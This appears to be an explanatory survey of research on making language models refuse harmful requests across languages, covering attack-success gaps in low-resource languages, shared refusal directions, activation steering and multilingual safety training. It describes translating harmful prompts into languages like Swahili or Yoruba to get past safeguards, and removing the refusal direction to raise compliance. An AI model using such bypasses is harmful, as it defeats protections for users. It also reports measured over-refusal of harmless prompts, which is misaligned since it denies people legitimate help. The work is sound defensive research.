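# Training language models to refuse harmful requests in every language by way of shared internal representations

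## Why refusal learned in English fails in other languages

Large language models learn to refuse harmful requests late in training, when most of the examples are in English, and the refusals often fail to carry over to other languages. A model that declines to answer "How can I build a bomb?" in English may well answer it in Swahili. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, measured the difference on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The model gave harmful answers to 4% of harmful prompts in English and to 56% of the same prompts in Swahili.

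Swahili is a low-resource language, which means little text in it is available for training. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers use a proxy for how much of it is in each language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) uses a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It classifies languages above 1% as high-resource and those below 0.1% as low-resource. Swahili's share is about 0.01%.

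Developers can close the gap by collecting safety examples in every language, but this is slow and expensive. Some methods, most of them from 2025 and 2026, instead try to tie refusal to internal representations that languages already share. Whether this can work depends on how a model handles different languages internally.

### How large the gap is

In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages raised their success rate against GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Deng and colleagues found around the same time that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to draw out harmful content, even when users did not intend to attack the model.

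Those rates are attack success rates, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. A lower rate means a safer model, but a model could reach zero by refusing everything, so researchers also measure over-refusal, which is how often a model refuses harmless requests. In most studies, another language model, called the judge, labels the answers.

The broadest recent figures come from Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They expanded 200 harmful requests into some 174,000 variants across 60 languages and put them to open models, along with harmless prompts of nearly identical wording. Some of their results, in per cent:

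| Model | Attack success, English | Attack success, mean of translations | Attack success, Yoruba | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 31.8 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.2 | 13.7 | 16.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 8.0 | 5.3 | 16.0 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B-IT | 0.3 | 1.9 | 15.5 | 25.1 |

The gap between English and other languages is no longer universal. Qwen3.5-27B complies with about 1% or less of harmful requests in every language and seldom refuses a harmless one. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B resists harmful requests about as well, but it refuses nearly a third of the harmless prompts. Testing Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, only in English would have missed the problem almost entirely. Averages can also hide failures in single languages. Apertus, a Swiss model, looks safe on average across the 60 languages,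 but it fails in Yoruba about fifty times as often as in English. It also refuses fewer harmless requests in Yoruba (3.1%) than in English (33.0%), so it refuses less in Yoruba whether or not the request is harmful.

Much of the research on shared representations uses smaller models from 2024, which show a large gap in refusal between languages. Aziz and colleagues tested three of them in 23 languages and found that refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. Commercial models seem to do better when harmful prompts are simply translated. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent single translated prompts to seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with rates of 13.0% in Swahili and 17.4% in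 Zulu. However, the study used only 47 prompts, and none of the models is current.

Figures for a single model can differ a great deal between studies. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but eight (10.7%) to the same prompts in Swahili. Yang and colleagues used the same benchmark with their own translations and judgements, and put the model's Swahili rate at 58%. Both studies found a gap between the languages, but its size is much less certain than either figure alone would indicate. A model can also have a low rate of unsafe answers because it is unable to produce the harmful content. In the first study, for example, the model could reproduce copyrighted song lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, because its Yoruba was too poor.

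### Layers, hidden states and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer computes a change to every vector and adds it to that vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To represent a whole prompt as one vector, researchers usually take the hidden state of its last token or average the hidden states of all its tokens.

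Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that a word's vector comes to reflect the words around it. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately. In simplified form, for a hidden state h:

a = σ(W_in · h)

new h = h + W_out · a

The matrix W_in expands h into a longer list a, the function σ suppresses most of its negative entries, and W_out maps the result back to the original length. Each entry of a is a neuron. Its value is how active the neuron is on this token, and the matching column of W_out determines what the neuron adds to the hidden state when active. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Who Bridges Safety?* to search for safety neurons, whose activity contributes to refusing harmful requests. An intervention can act on the hidden state at a chosen layer or change only the weights of chosen neurons.

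### How developers train refusal

A model first learns from a very large body of general text, which does not teach it to refuse. It learns to refuse afterwards, commonly through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair prompts with example answers, such as a harmful request with a short refusal. Training adjusts the weights to make each token of the answer more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it.

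Preference training starts from judgements about answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs two answers to each prompt x, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, and minimises

−log σ( β [ log P(y⁺|x)/P_ref(y⁺|x) − log P(y⁻|x)/P_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, P_ref is the probability assigned by a frozen copy from before this stage, and β scales the comparison. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the worse answer to the better one, relative to the copy. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses individual answers labelled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs.

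The two training stages, fine-tuning and DPO, can have opposite effects on over-refusal. When Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B on multilingual safety data, attack success fell from 21.5% to 4.3%, but over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. DPO then reduced over-refusal to 19.8% and attack success to 2.9%.

These losses don't separate a prompt's meaning from its wording. If all the harmful examples are in a few languages, the model can lower its loss by learning to recognize harmful prompts in those languages alone. Yang and colleagues trained models on English, Chinese and Korean safety data and then tested them in Swahili. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate in Swahili went from 56% to 51% after supervised fine-tuning, 47% after DPO and 57% after KTO, although its English rate was by then 2% or less. Llama-3.1-8B improved more, from 46% to 38% after supervised fine-tuning and to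 19% after either DPO or KTO. Ordinary training therefore sometimes lowers attack success in a language it didn't cover, but the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

### What languages share in the middle layers

Researchers studying how models process several languages have come to agree on a rough account in which early layers turn the words of a particular language into a more general representation, middle layers work on that representation, and late layers turn the result into words of the output language. The evidence for this account varies in strength.

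Much of the evidence for shared representations is correlational. Researchers feed a model the same text in two languages and compare the hidden states layer by layer. *LinguaMap* (2026) reports that the similarity between English and five other languages rises sharply in the early layers, holds through the middle and drops at the end. Yang and colleagues find a similar pattern and call the layer where meaning most outweighs language the semantic bottleneck. But similarity alone proves little, because *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) found the same rise in the middle layers whether Finnish sentences were paired with their English translations or with random English sentences. The same paper offers stronger evidence from counting neurons, finding that close to 60% of those in the layers where sharing peaks were highly language-agnostic.

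Experiments that intervene in the model give stronger evidence. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see what changes. They looked for items that a model handles well in one language and badly in another, such as a sentence it can translate into English from Hindi but not from Kashmiri. They then copied the hidden state of the last prompt token from the successful run into the failing run, one layer at a time. As a control, they did the same with a state from an unrelated item.

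In Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers, the effects appeared in a clear order. At layers 15 and 16, the copied state could switch the output to English, whichever item it came from. Its content began to matter at layer 17. On multiple-choice reading questions that the model had got wrong in the weaker language, a state copied from the matching question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while a state from another question stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. The choice of a particular language other than English came only at layer 24. Two other models showed the same order at different depths. This is good evidence that models can use middle-layer content copied from another language. But the tests covered translation and reading in models without safety training, so they leave open whether refusal transfers the same way.

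*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result using a different method. If a model translates through a shared representation, its skill at translating between two languages should be predictable from its skill in each one alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, scores on a general-knowledge test in the two languages explained 73.9% of the variation in translation quality, and adding an interaction term raised that only to 74.1%. The paper also found that the attention heads that matter most for translation influence grammatical choices within a single language. The test of this causal effect covered eight languages, most of them well-resourced, so it provides little evidence about Yoruba or Swahili.

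The most direct challenge to the idea of shared representations is Martins and Dunn (2026), *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, which finds these features throughout the model. They ran 400,000 parliamentary sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French through Llama 3.2 1B and compared each hidden state with the average for each language. Even at layer 8 of 16, where the representation should be most general, at least 98% of hidden states were closest to the average for their own language. Language identity was also strongly recoverable throughout the model with a classifier for over 200 languages.

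The two sets of findings can both hold, because a hidden state has thousands of dimensions, enough to carry both the language of a sentence and its meaning. Martins and Dunn, who tested a very small model, show that the middle layers contain information about the language. Qian and Scherrer show that these layers also contain information about the content, in a form that works across languages. Choosing a middle layer for safety training therefore does not guarantee success, since refusal could still come to depend on the part of the hidden state that marks the language. The degree of sharing also varies. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) traced subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and found that models reuse the same internal mechanisms most readily where languages perform the same grammatical operation, and otherwise only in part.

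### The common idea, and two ways it can fail

The methods assume that if a model understands a request in Swahili, and represents its meaning much as it represents the English version, then refusal that depends on that meaning should work in Swahili without any Swahili safety data. Yang and colleagues describe the current gap as a mismatch between understanding, which generalises across languages, and safety training, which does not. Miao and colleagues give an example in which a model answers a general-knowledge question correctly in a language other than English and then complies with a harmful request in the same language, so poor comprehension cannot be the whole explanation. The assumption does not cover languages the model cannot follow, because the model then represents little of the meaning that refusal depends on. Marx and Dunaiski, for example, got a good deal of irrelevant or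 garbled text in Zulu and Xhosa.

Even when a model understands a language well enough, refusal can fail to transfer because the model does not represent harm clearly in that language. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts often overlap outside English, leaving only a weak signal for refusal. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) adds that the representation of harm degrades in lower-resource languages when the harmless prompts used for comparison are harder to tell from harmful ones.

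Alternatively, the model may represent the harm well enough but not act on it. Aziz and colleagues argue that this explains many failures. In their three models, a measure of harmfulness derived from high-resource languages still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in low-resource languages, but the harmful prompts scored lower and so reached the refusal threshold less often. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a more extreme weakening in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, where harmful prompts mostly kept less than 10% of the refusal signal they produce in English. A weakened signal would also fit the Apertus figures for Yoruba, where refusals of harmful and harmless prompts fell together, though Aziz and colleagues did not test that model.

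The two failures look the same to the user, who gets a harmful answer either way, but they need different repairs. If the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts overlap, training has to change them until they separate. If they are already separate, it may be enough to lower the threshold for refusal in that language, or to strengthen the signal while the model runs, without changing its weights.

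## One refusal direction tested in many languages

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues showed that refusal in English depends largely on a single direction in a model's hidden states. Moving a hidden state along this direction makes the model more likely to refuse, and moving it the opposite way makes refusal less likely. Wang and colleagues tested whether the same direction governs refusal in other languages. If it does, methods that tie refusal to shared representations have a specific direction to target.

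To find the direction, they gave a model some harmful and some harmless prompts and averaged the hidden states of each set at a layer l and a token position i. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

r(i, l) = v_harmful(i, l) − v_harmless(i, l)

The vector r points from the model's average activation on harmless prompts to its average activation on harmful ones. Each combination of layer and token position gives a different candidate for r. Wang and colleagues considered only the last few tokens before the answer begins, which belong to the chat format and are the same for every prompt. They rejected candidates that disturbed the model's predictions more generally, then kept the one with the largest effect on refusal.

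The formula contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones, whether or not the model refuses them. To tie the vector to refusal, the researchers first dropped harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse. They judged this by the probability the model assigned to words that typically open a refusal in each language, such as "I" or "Sorry" in English. For Llama-3.1-8B, the typical opening in Yoruba was also the English "I", which suggests that when the model refused a Yoruba request, it often did so in English.

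### The PolyRefuse prompts

The prompts come from PolyRefuse, a dataset that Wang and colleagues built for this purpose. They took harmful requests from three English safety benchmarks and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and translated them with Google Translate into 13 more languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. In each language, they computed the direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and used another 572 harmful prompts for testing.

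The study covered models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and examined three models most closely. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful test prompts in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 9.6% in English and 74.0% in Yoruba, and Gemma-2-9B with 0.4% and 56.6%. Compliance rates in most other languages were much closer to the English rates than to the Yoruba ones, though Llama complied with 25.0% of the prompts in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean.

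These rates count every answer that is not a refusal, so they overstate the harm somewhat. In one Korean example, the model agreed to write a social media campaign shaming overweight people but produced one that encouraged them to feel good about their bodies. The rates also depend on which model judges the answers. Wang and colleagues translated the answers into English and had WildGuard, an open moderation model, label them. Aziz and colleagues gave the same Yoruba prompts to the same three models but used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. By their count, Gemma failed to refuse only 33% of the prompts and Qwen 57%, while Llama's rate of 79% was close to the one Wang and colleagues reported.

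### Adding the direction to make models refuse

Wang and colleagues computed refusal directions from English, German and Thai prompts. While a model processed a harmful prompt in any of the languages, they added a multiple of one of these directions to the hidden state x of every token at a single layer:

x′ = x + α · r

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the researchers add the direction. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The German and Thai directions worked about as well, and compliance ended at or near zero in most languages in all three models. Compliance stayed higher in Yoruba than in the other languages whichever direction the researchers added.

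In the reverse test, removing the English refusal direction from a model sharply raised its compliance in the other languages, which is strong evidence that refusal in all of them depends on something they share. This finding concerns refusals of harmful requests, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusals for reasons other than safety partly depend on additional directions.

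The addition test used only harmful prompts, so it did not measure over-refusal. It showed that adding the direction can produce refusals in many languages, but not whether the model can still distinguish prompts it should refuse from those it should answer.

### Parallel directions and weaker separation

If a direction computed in English works in German, the German direction should point roughly the same way. Wang and colleagues checked this with cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The directions of different languages were nearly parallel, especially around the layers where the refusal direction was strongest. In Llama, it was strongest around layer 12 of 32, within the middle layers that previous studies found to carry content across languages.

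Harmful and harmless prompts nonetheless formed less distinct groups outside English. In plots of the hidden states, the harmful prompts that the model had answered lay between the harmful prompts it had refused and the harmless ones. This position affects whether the model refuses, because shifting the hidden states of the answered prompts towards those of the refused ones restored refusal in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and language. That test covered German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Chinese, but not Yoruba.

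An invented example with two-dimensional hidden states shows how directions can be parallel while refusal still fails. The first coordinate stands for harm and the second for language. The model refuses whenever the first coordinate is above 2.5.

| | Average harmful prompt | Average harmless prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Swahili | (2, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) |

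The two differences point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, but the English difference is three times as long. The average harmful prompt reaches 4 in English, well past the threshold, but only 2 in Swahili, so the model refuses the English prompt and answers the Swahili one.

Adding 0.3 of the English vector raises every first coordinate by 0.9. The harmful Swahili prompt moves to 2.9 and the model refuses it, while the harmless prompts move to 1.9 and the model still answers them. Adding 0.6 raises every first coordinate by 1.8. Harmless prompts then reach 2.8 in both languages, and the model refuses them too. For these averages, any α between about 0.17 and 0.5 makes the model refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones.

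Real prompts vary around their averages, which makes the problem harder. Suppose the first coordinate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. In English, the averages lie three standard deviations on either side of the threshold, and the model makes almost no mistakes. In Swahili, the averages are only two standard deviations apart. The best compromise is to add a third of the English vector, which puts the threshold halfway between the two averages, but the model still answers about 16% of harmful prompts and refuses about 16% of harmless ones. Adding more of the vector would make the model answer fewer harmful prompts but refuse more harmless ones, because it moves both groups by the same amount. Reducing both errors would take training that moves the groups apart.

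Experiments on real models show the same side effect. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that adding refusal directions generally made models refuse prompts they would otherwise accept. The effect was strongest in Llama and weakest in Gemma. In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) pushed Llama-3-8B along the English refusal direction. Refusal of harmful prompts in Igala, a Nigerian language, rose by 81 percentage points, but the model also refused every harmless prompt.

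### Why Yoruba does not fit the explanation

Wang and colleagues blame the failures outside English on weak separation. To measure it, they used the Silhouette score, a standard measure of how well points form groups. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to the other prompts in its own group and b its average distance to the prompts in the other group. The prompt's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

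and the figure for a language is the average over all its prompts. A value near 1 means tight groups that lie far apart, and a value near 0 means that the groups overlap. The table sets these scores beside the compliance rates from the same study.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: compliance (%) | Llama: Silhouette | Qwen2.5-7B: compliance (%) | Qwen: Silhouette | Gemma-2-9B: compliance (%) | Gemma: Silhouette |
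|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 0.496 | 9.6 | 0.389 | 0.4 | 0.306 |
| German | 3.5 | 0.218 | 13.5 | 0.241 | 1.4 | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 0.227 | 14.9 | 0.196 | 3.1 | 0.283 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 0.241 | 21.0 | 0.214 | 4.5 | 0.276 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.317 | 74.0 | 0.288 | 56.6 | 0.230 |

English has the highest score in every model, as the explanation predicts. But in Llama, Yoruba scores higher than German (0.317 against 0.218), although the model complies with harmful requests more than twenty times as often in Yoruba as in German. Qwen shows the same reversal. Yoruba has the lowest score only in Gemma.

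Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts lie close together, which raises the score even if they are not far from the harmless ones. This is plausible, but it means the score is a poor guide to safety in the language where refusal fails most. The score depends on the distance between the groups relative to their spread, not on where either group lies relative to the refusal threshold. If the Swahili prompts in the invented example varied very little, their score would be close to 1, but the model would still answer nearly all the harmful ones.

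Yoruba may therefore have the weakened signal that Aziz and colleagues found across low-resource languages, where refusal peaked only when they added more of a shared direction. A language can also have both problems at once.

PolyRefuse may also overstate how well models separate harmful from harmless prompts, because its harmless prompts are Alpaca instructions, which are plainly innocent and differ from the harmful ones in style. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* tested how well a classifier trained on English hidden states could tell harmful from harmless prompts in other languages, first with Alpaca instructions and then with harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. It measured the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. On Qwen2.5-7B, the harder prompts barely changed the score in French, from 1.000 to 0.993,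 but lowered it from 0.991 to 0.786 in Swahili and from 0.977 to 0.561 in Amharic. Good separation on PolyRefuse is therefore weak evidence that a model represents harm well in a low-resource language.

### A replication in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Wang and colleagues concluded that the shared direction does not seem to depend on a language's resource level, but Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language among their 14, was the exception. In October 2026, Ivanova's *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* added three languages to PolyRefuse and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a larger model from one of the same families. The added languages were Belarusian, which is Slavic; Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia; and Tajik, which is closely related to Persian.

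On a common scale of language resources from 0 to 5, Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1, below Yoruba in class 2. Belarusian is in class 3, the same as Thai, so it is a less severe test than the other two. Ivanova's main results, with English and Yoruba for comparison, were:

| Language | Compliance before (%) | Compliance after adding the English direction (%) | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
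| English | 4.9 | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 0.065 |

In Gemma, the English direction almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian and roughly halved it in Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba, where it fell from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Separation followed compliance much more closely than in the first study, and Yoruba no longer stood out. Because these results come from only one model, and a different one, they do not explain why Yoruba scored so high in Llama and the smaller Qwen.

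Ivanova also computed a direction from each new language and tested whether taking it out weakened refusal elsewhere. Tajik and Bashkir pose a difficulty here because the model already complies with nearly everything, which leaves compliance little room to rise. She therefore divided the change by the room available:

Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

Here c is the compliance rate. Δ is 1 if all remaining refusals disappeared, 0 if there was no effect, and negative if the model refused more often than before. The English direction had a large effect in every language. The Belarusian direction scored between 0.56 and 1 in most cases, but only 0.13 in Bashkir. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English (0.01) and scored −1.30 in Bashkir itself, so it does not seem to drive refusal.

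Ivanova describes the universality of refusal directions as a matter of degree. She sorts languages into three tiers by how reliably the model refuses in them: safety-aligned (English), partially aligned (Belarusian), and strongly misaligned (Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba). She reports that directions from the first two tiers transfer broadly, while those from the third do not reliably affect refusal in any language she tested.

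Her own figures for Tajik are less clear-cut. The Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from about 25% to 72%, a Δ of about 0.63. In English it raised compliance from 5% to 33%. These effects are smaller than those of the English and Belarusian directions but far from zero, so the evidence that a direction can have no effect comes mainly from Bashkir. The Δ values for Tajik and Bashkir as targets are also based on few prompts. The model initially refused only about 46 of the 572 harmful Tajik prompts (8%).

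### How far the two studies disagree

The studies agree more about what transfers than their conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues limited their main claim to safety-aligned languages and had already found that refusal directions computed from Yoruba transferred poorly. The Bashkir results extend that finding to a second language, and the Tajik results partly support it.

Ivanova's graded account also fits the first study's data better than a division into aligned and misaligned languages. Wang and colleagues flagged compliance above 10% as a sign of weakness, yet Qwen2.5-7B exceeded that level in German, Chinese and Thai, the three languages they picked as safety-aligned sources. They also counted Japanese and Korean as aligned, although Llama's compliance in both was slightly higher than the 24.7% Ivanova measured in Belarusian. Directions from all these languages transferred well, so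 a language can supply a usable direction even when the model complies with a fifth or more of harmful requests in it.

Wang and colleagues report nearly parallel refusal directions in all the languages they examined, including Yoruba, but Ivanova found this only for Belarusian. At layer 30, where she took the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it, and the Tajik and Yoruba directions also diverged from it. The Bashkir direction aligned best with English at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25. These languages may therefore have a refusal-related signal at a different depth, which would be a problem for any method that acts on the same layer in every language. Ivanova tested only one model, so the shift could be specific to that model.

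Poor translation could explain some of the results in both studies. If a harmful prompt loses its meaning in translation, the model is less likely to refuse it, and a direction computed from many such prompts will be weak. Wang and colleagues translated their test prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Yoruba scored 72 out of 100 for similarity, while the other ten languages they checked scored between 82 and 91. Ivanova reviewed her translations by hand, but relied on her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian to do so. She was least confident about Bashkir, the language that produced her strongest negative result.

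The evidence is strongest for directions computed in English, which affected refusal in every language the two studies tested. For low-resource languages, this favours using the English direction over computing one in the language itself from prompts that the model rarely refuses. Both studies added the direction only to harmful prompts, so we don't know how much it would increase over-refusal. There may be little room for an increase in Yoruba, where Aziz and colleagues found that Gemma refused 30% of harmless PolyRefuse prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B 40%, without any direction added.

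## The alternative: safety training on answers in each language

Developers can also try to close the gap by extending ordinary safety training to every language they want to cover, using safe answers written in each one. This doesn't require looking inside the model, so methods that work on shared representations need to improve on it to justify their extra complexity.

The usual objection to this approach is that safety data in many languages are scarce and expensive. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and collected about 900 in each language. That was too few for training, so they had a language model generate variations on a sample of them. Training on six of the languages then cut harmful answers by a little over half. More recent projects use machine translation and generated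 text instead of human writers.

### MPO: copying the English margin between safe and harmful answers

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start from a quantity they call the reward gap, which measures how strongly a model favours a safe answer over a harmful one. For a prompt x with a safe answer y⁺ and a harmful answer y⁻, it is

RG = (1/|y⁺|) log P(y⁺|x) − (1/|y⁻|) log P(y⁻|x)

P has the same meaning as in the DPO loss, and |y| is the answer's length in tokens. Dividing by length matters because each additional token lowers a text's probability, and harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals.

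In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English, so a typical token of the safe answer was nearly five times as probable as one from the harmful answer. The gap was 0.60 in Arabic and 0.05 in Swahili, where the two answers were about equally probable per token. Attack success rose as the gap shrank, from 9% in English to 15% in Arabic and 57% in Swahili.

MPO trains the model to reproduce the English gap in other languages. English serves as the anchor language, the one whose safety behaviour the method carries over. The loss, averaged over the training examples, is

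L = (β · RG_target − RG_anchor)² + ‖h − h_ref‖²

RG_target is the gap for an example in the language being trained, and it changes as the model learns. RG_anchor is the gap for the same example in English, which Zhao and colleagues compute with a frozen copy of the original model. They set the scaling factor β to 1 for Llama and 1.5 for the other two models they trained. At 1.5, the gap in the target language only has to reach two thirds of the English gap.

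For an average Swahili example in Llama, the first term starts at (0.05 − 1.58)² ≈ 2.3. It reaches zero when the Swahili gap equals the English one and rises again if the Swahili gap becomes wider than that, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

The second term protects the model's English abilities. h is the hidden state of the English prompt's last token, and h_ref is the same hidden state in the frozen copy, so the loss rises if training changes how the model represents English prompts. This is the only part of MPO that involves hidden states, and it doesn't make the model's representations of other languages more like those of English.

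Zhao and colleagues built a small training set from 100 harmful English prompts. They used the model's own refusals as the safe answers and took the harmful answers from an existing dataset. They then translated the pairs into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili with Google Translate, which brought the total to 700.

On MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts that native speakers translated from English, MPO lowered Llama's average attack success rate from 32% to about 6%, compared with 15% after DPO on the same data. The difference was largest in Swahili, where MPO lowered the rate from 38% to 11% and DPO left it at 37%. For Gemma-2-9B, which was safer to begin with, MPO lowered the average from 11% to 7%.

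Qwen2.5-7B improved much less, from 38% to 30%, and its Swahili rate fell only from 98% to 92%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor Swahili. They counted irrelevant answers as successful attacks, so part of that 92% is probably answers that wouldn't help anyone do harm.

MPO had little effect on general ability. Llama's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations from 1 to 10, went from 7.31 to 7.25 in English and from 4.81 to 4.92 on average in the other six languages. Its score on a multilingual knowledge test fell by less than a point.

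### How much the English gap contributes

Zhao and colleagues argue that MPO works because the English gap is a reliable guide for each individual example. To test this, they replaced it with a fixed number or with the gap from another language. Their results for Llama suggest that the size of the target matters more than its source:

| Target for the reward gap | Average size of target | Attack success on MultiJail (%) | MT-Bench, all languages |
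|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 32 | 5.17 |
| Bengali gap | 0.04 | 58 | – |
| Fixed | 0.1 | 57 | 4.82 |
| Fixed | 0.5 | 21 | 5.09 |
| Arabic gap | 0.60 | 17 | – |
| Fixed | 1.0 | 7 | 4.99 |
| Fixed | 1.58 | 5 | 5.17 |
| English gap (MPO) | 1.58 | 6 | 5.25 |
| Fixed | 2.0 | 2 | 4.47 |

A fixed target of 1.58, the average English gap, worked about as well as using each example's own English gap. Zhao and colleagues call the gains from the fixed target limited, but the full method's only visible advantage is 0.08 points on MT-Bench. Using the Bengali or Arabic gaps also gave results close to those of fixed targets of similar size. English therefore seems to help mainly by providing a target of suitable size. Smaller targets left the model less safe, and a larger one damaged its general ability.

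The study did not measure over-refusal, although every training pair taught the model to prefer a refusal, and it did not test languages outside the training set. Its safety gains are also uncertain, because a public MPO version of Llama was no safer than the original under the judge that Neuwinger and colleagues used.

### Templates for 44 languages

Machine translation of harmful prompts has a practical obstacle, which is that well-aligned language models often refuse to translate them. Neuwinger and colleagues avoid this by removing the harmful words first. Their method has four main steps:

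1. A language model finds the short phrases that make an English prompt harmful and replaces each with a labelled slot, such as "illicit substance".
2. The model translates the remaining template, which is now harmless enough that it seldom refuses.
3. It fills the slots directly in the target language. Harmful phrases recreate the original kind of request, and harmless ones produce an innocent request with nearly the same wording.
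4. Where possible, it also makes versions that name real local groups, organisations or events.

Gemma-4-31B generated and translated the prompts, and a model from a different family checked the results at each stage. The process turned 2,500 English prompts into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. The researchers reserved everything derived from 500 of the original prompts for testing, so no variant of a test prompt could appear in training.

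They also asked safety experts to check a sample in 11 languages that the experts spoke well. The experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, often because a prompt labeled harmless still seemed harmful to them. Some refusals of these prompts could therefore be reasonable, so the measured over-refusal rate may be too high.

Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mix of refusals, helpful answers and general instruction data, which made up nearly three quarters of the mix. They then applied DPO to answers sampled from the fine-tuned models. The table shows each model before and after both stages. The safety figures are averages over up to 60 languages, and MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics) are English tests.

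| Model | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 61.6 → 61.7 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 70.2 → 64.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 67.1 → 62.3 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 72.0 → 63.6 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Attack success fell to 3% or less in all four models, but mathematics scores dropped by 7 to 16 points. The safety data may not be the main cause of the drop. When the researchers trained base models, which had no earlier instruction training, on the safety data alone, mathematics scores stayed about the same or rose in four of five model families. They suggest the quality of the general instruction data may explain part of the loss.

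Over-refusal also rose much more in some languages than on average. Olmo's rate rose from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili, and Apertus-8B's from 0% to 27.3% in Yoruba, although the training data covered both languages. Some of these rates may be based on few prompts, because in at least one language the researchers had fewer than 30 answers they could score.

### RefusEU: which languages to train on

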